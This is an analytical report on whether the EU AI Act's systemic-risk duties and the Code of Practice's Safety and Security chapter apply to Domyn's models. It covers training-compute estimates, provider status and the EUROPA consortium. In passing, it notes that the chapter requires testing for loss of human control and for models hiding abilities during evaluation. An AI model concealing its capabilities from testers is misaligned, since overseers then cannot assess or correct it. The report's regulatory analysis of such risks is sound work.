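The AI Accountability Lab's *Domyn Large* (2026), the detailed evaluation, is dated 21 July and gives scores of 83.2% for transparency and 81.8% for usefulness. Most of the transparency points Domyn lost were for changing the official template and merging some fields. Domyn also described how it removed "unwanted" content where the template covers illegal content. It scored only 40% for correctness in the section on public datasets, which would fit the problems with dates and sources, although the lab does not give the exact reason. The lab also recorded Domyn Large as a new model, whereas Domyn calls it a modification of Colosseum 355B, so the evaluation may need correcting.

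The lab's researchers assume that statements are correct unless the summary contradicts itself, so a high grade does not mean that they have verified Domyn's claims. Domyn therefore scored 98% for transparency in the section that contains its unsupported claim about opt-outs. It scored zero for accessibility in the same section, perhaps because it gave no address for removal requests.

The grades also don't measure whether a company follows the Code, since the Act requires the summary even from companies that never signed. Meta, which never signed, has a C and a D+ for each of its graded summaries, the same as most of Anthropic's. The lab also notes a report by the news outlet Euractiv that the AI Office is investigating compliance with the summary requirement, so the inconsistent dates and the missing entry for Dolma could matter more for Domyn than its B+.

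## Safety and security: whether the third chapter binds Domyn

The duties in Article 55 apply to Domyn only if it provides a model with systemic risk, and signing the Safety and Security chapter affects only how it would prove compliance. Those duties could arise from Domyn Large, which is already on the market, or from the larger model that its consortium is to build.

### What the chapter requires

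The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains ten commitments. A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it will assess and limit systemic risk. The framework must define risk levels by measurable model capabilities, describe the protections each level requires, and estimate when the signatory's models will reach the next level. The signatory must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before launching that model.

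The signatory must then carry out a full risk assessment before launch. It always has to consider four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

It must also look for other risks, for example to fundamental rights. For each risk, it writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Its testers must try to bring out everything the model can do and allow for the chance that it is hiding abilities during tests. With some exceptions, independent evaluators must also test the model.

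A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin. Otherwise it has to add protections, or restrict or withdraw the model, and assess it again. Each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them to the AI Office.

Protections against misuse include filtering the training data and training the model to refuse certain requests. The company must also protect the model's weights from theft by insiders and outside attackers. The chapter requires security that can withstand an outside team comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

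The company should give the AI Office a Model Report by launch, with test results, sample outputs and an explanation of why it considers the risks acceptable. For its most capable models, the company generally updates this report at least every six months. It must also report serious incidents within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

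### What smaller companies can skip

The three reliefs that Domyn welcomed in July 2025 all have limits. SMEs and SMCs may shorten their Model Reports only as far as their size and capacity require. One person may oversee systemic risk in place of a committee, but that person should be a board member. The AI Office may help with monitoring after launch and with outside evaluations, but it does not have to.

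Domyn could use two other relaxed requirements that it did not mention in its announcement. A larger company should have an executive who monitors systemic risk and has no responsibility for research or products. The version for smaller companies includes the monitoring role but omits the second condition. A smaller company's board can also review the risk process periodically without support from an internal audit function.

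These concessions all concern reporting, organisation and outside help. Small companies get no exemption from testing, security or the incident deadlines, and testing would probably be the hardest part for a company of about 200 people. The chapter gives a relevant doctorate or three years' experience as examples of the qualifications evaluators should have, and at least 20 working days as an appropriate length for most evaluations.

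Domyn could draw on two published documents rather than design everything itself. The *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, is a draft framework based mainly on this chapter. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a detailed checklist for dividing responsibility for risk within a company.

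Domyn said that the final Code reinforced the call for simpler SME procedures. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, and the final text has ten. This reduction only weakly supports Domyn's statement, because the drafters may have merged commitments without removing requirements, and the change affected companies of every size.

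A company small enough to qualify for these reliefs can still have a model subject to the duties, because EU law measures a company's size by its staff and finances but presumes systemic risk from a model's training compute, which a company can rent. Domyn rented compute to train Colosseum 355B, the model from which it made Domyn Large. Nvidia's *Continued Pretraining of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Sovereign AI and Regulated Industries* reports that Domyn gained access to more than 3,000 H100 chips in less than a week and finished the main training within two months.

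### How much compute went into Colosseum and Domyn Large

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for estimating the training compute of large, dense language models, which use all their parameters for every token:

Training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

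According to Nvidia, Domyn built Colosseum by taking an existing model, continuing its training, and adding several layers to bring it to 355 billion parameters. The two companies give different token counts. Domyn's are in *Domyn-Large* (2026), its account of how it built the later model. The table applies the formula to both companies' counts, using 355 billion parameters throughout.

| | Domyn's token counts | Nvidia's token counts |
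|---|---|---|
| Original training | 11 trillion tokens: 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 8 trillion tokens: 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Continued training | 2 trillion tokens: 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.5 trillion tokens: 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Total | 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Continued training as a share of the original | 18% | 31% |

Both totals are more than twice the 10^25 threshold, so the 30% margin of error the Commission allows for estimates would not bring either below it.

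The figures for continued training also fit the reported hardware. Nvidia says that Domyn used 2,880 H100 chips for the full-sized model and reached up to 37% of their theoretical performance. At that rate, two months of uninterrupted use would supply about 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The totals are somewhat too high, because the original model had fewer than 355 billion parameters. Neither company names that model or its maker. The published design resembles Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, but neither company confirms a connection. The original model's exact size makes little difference to whether Colosseum passed the threshold. With either set of token counts, the total would be below 10^25 only if the original model had fewer than about 100 billion parameters, and Domyn could hardly have expanded a model of that size to 355 billion by adding several layers.

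Making Domyn Large from Colosseum added less than 1% to Colosseum's total compute. Domyn pruned Colosseum to about 260 billion parameters by removing layers and narrowing those that remained. It then recovered most of the lost performance by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, using about 0.5 billion tokens. Domyn trained the resulting model on about 50 billion more tokens. Together these steps took about 8 × 10^22 FLOP. Fine-tuning on 2.5 million examples added at most another 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming every example was as long as the model could accept.

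### Whose compute counts

Whether Domyn Large is above the threshold depends on how much of this earlier training compute counts toward it. The Commission's guidelines include the compute used to produce any existing weights that a developer builds into a new model. Pruning keeps many of the larger model's weights, so on the most natural reading, Colosseum's total compute counts toward Domyn Large.

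Domyn could cite another rule, which excludes the compute used to train a parent model for distillation. If that rule covered Colosseum, Domyn Large would be far below the threshold. But the argument looks weak, because Domyn Large started with Colosseum's weights as well as learning from its outputs.

The Commission also treats everything a provider does to a model after its first large training run as part of that model's lifecycle. If Domyn is the provider of Colosseum, Domyn Large is probably a later version of the same model, despite its new name and smaller size.

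It is less clear that Domyn is the provider of Colosseum for this purpose, because another developer appears to have done the original training. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it changes the model significantly. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission says in its general FAQ that this happens only in exceptional circumstances.

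Domyn is below one third on both sets of figures, but only slightly on Nvidia's. If the original model had fewer than about 330 billion parameters, Nvidia's token counts could put Domyn above one third. The two companies may also have divided the training at different points. If Domyn did some of what it now describes as original training, its share would be higher than 18%.

Below one third, Domyn would probably not be the provider of Colosseum, and it could reasonably argue that it has no Article 55 duties for Domyn Large either. Above one third, it would be the provider, and if the original model was classified as having systemic risk, the modified model would be presumed to have it too.

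Domyn's public summary for Domyn Large suggests that the company sees itself as the provider of the whole model. A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model only has to describe the data it added, but Domyn reports 11.1 trillion tokens, far more than the 50 billion or so it used after pruning. Training a model with 260 billion parameters on 11.1 trillion tokens takes 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The summary does not determine Domyn's legal status, but it would make it awkward for Domyn to argue that it was not responsible for the original training.

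A model above the threshold can still avoid the classification if its provider shows that the model does not match the most advanced ones. Domyn would have a good case, because Colosseum scored 82% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and Domyn built its successor mainly for business tasks such as querying databases. The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, so the standard rises as other companies improve their models.

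But Domyn would have to make this case to the Commission, and it would have the burden of proof. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the threshold, and can be fined if it doesn't. It must also comply with Article 55 while the Commission considers its arguments. For Domyn Large, the first practical duty would therefore be to submit a calculation like this one.

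The compliance date is also uncertain. Nvidia was offering Colosseum in its catalogue by June 2025. If that put the model on the EU market, its provider has until August 2027 to comply. This extension covers the model's whole lifecycle, so it might also apply to Domyn Large if that is a later version of Colosseum. If Domyn Large is a separate model, the duties have applied since its launch in March 2026.

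These calculations are estimates from public figures, not a legal ruling. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Outsiders also might not know if Domyn had already acted, because the chapter requires signatories to send their frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office, but to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

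If the chapter does apply to Domyn Large, an exemption from all of its security measures could matter more than the reliefs for small companies. The exemption covers any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Domyn might also avoid outside evaluations by showing that Domyn Large is no more dangerous than a model already accepted as safe, such as Colosseum. That would be harder, because Domyn says it improved on Colosseum's reasoning and handling of long documents.

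### EUROPA

The same question could arise with Domyn's next large model, without the complication of training done by another developer. On 19 June 2026 the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by Domyn, as winner of its Frontier AI Grand Challenge. The consortium's model is to be open source and cover all 24 official EU languages, according to the Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026).

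The consortium will receive up to 2.5% of the capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's network of supercomputers, for one year (Domyn, 2026). Domyn's partner is the German research organisation Fraunhofer (Petryszyn, 2026), specifically its institutes IAIS and IIS (葉, 2026). As of the end of October 2026, the plan was reportedly to build a model with about 500 billion parameters and release it in 2027 (葉, 2026).

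Whether the model passes 10^25 FLOP depends heavily on its design. A dense model with 400 billion parameters would pass that threshold after training on about 4.2 trillion tokens, and one with 500 billion after about 3.3 trillion. Domyn has used far more data than that for much smaller models. For example, it trained Domyn Edge, a 4-billion-parameter model released in October 2026, on 13 trillion tokens.

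EUROPA will probably be a mixture-of-experts model rather than a dense one, meaning that only part of it would process each token. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), which launched the competition, encouraged such designs, and heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* reports that the developers are using one. The calculation would then count only the active parameters. To reach the threshold, EUROPA would need about 42 trillion tokens with 40 billion active parameters, or about 128 billion active parameters with 13 trillion tokens.

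The consortium has not said how many active parameters EUROPA will have, so the model could fall on either side of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The computing award does not resolve this. At the efficiency Domyn achieved with Colosseum, 10^25 FLOP would take roughly 870 H100 chips running for a year, and an award of 2.5% would supply that only if the whole network were equivalent to about 35,000 such chips. Domyn could add capacity from its own supercomputer, and if the consortium started from Colosseum's weights, the compute used to train Colosseum would probably count as well.

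A mixture-of-experts model below the threshold could still be in the systemic-risk class, because the test is whether its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission says EUROPA should "perform at the forefront of global AI capabilities". If it does, Domyn could hardly argue that the model is outside the class. Domyn would have a good argument for exemption if the model were well behind the leading ones, but the project would then have missed its main goal. The Commission, which chose and supported the project, would have to decide whether the model is in the class.

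Domyn would probably be the responsible provider. Under the guidelines, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator, though it could be the consortium itself. The provider should estimate the model's training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the provider must notify the Commission at that point, so the duties could begin well before the planned release in 2027.

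Releasing the model as open source would not remove these duties. The documentation exemption that applies to Domyn Small does not cover models with systemic risk, and Article 55 has no similar exemption. The documentation exemption exists because publishing a model's weights and design makes it more transparent, but transparency does not make a dangerous model safe.

Publishing the model's weights would end the duty to protect them from theft, but it would make another part of the chapter harder to meet. Users could retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and Domyn could not recall copies already downloaded. The chapter requires protections that suit how a company distributes its model, so Domyn would need strong evidence before release that the model was safe even if people tried to misuse it.

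Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to check such evidence itself. It can evaluate models before release and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### Sharka's attack on the larger laboratories

In an interview published on 28 September 2026, Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of lying about safety and spoke of "a big lie that is driving an unreasonable conversation", VandeHei reported.

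ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) also questioned the laboratories' motives, asking what they had to gain from their warnings and noting that they were trying to shape how governments control the technology. Sharka has a commercial interest too, because Domyn sells its models as an alternative to theirs.

An accusation of lying, however, implies that the laboratories do not believe their own warnings, which later reporting makes hard to accept. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who described a dangerously fast-growing gap between the power of AI and human control over it. The sources could be wrong about the danger, but their fears appear to be sincere.

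Sharka's view does not formally conflict with Domyn's signature. A signatory can believe that other companies exaggerate the risks, as long as it tests its own models properly. But the chapter requires every company it covers to investigate loss of control and the other three listed risks, whatever its executives expect to find. It also calls for a healthy risk culture, in which leaders set the tone and staff can challenge decisions. If EUROPA's testers found a serious danger, they would have to report it within a company whose founder has called other developers' safety warnings a lie.
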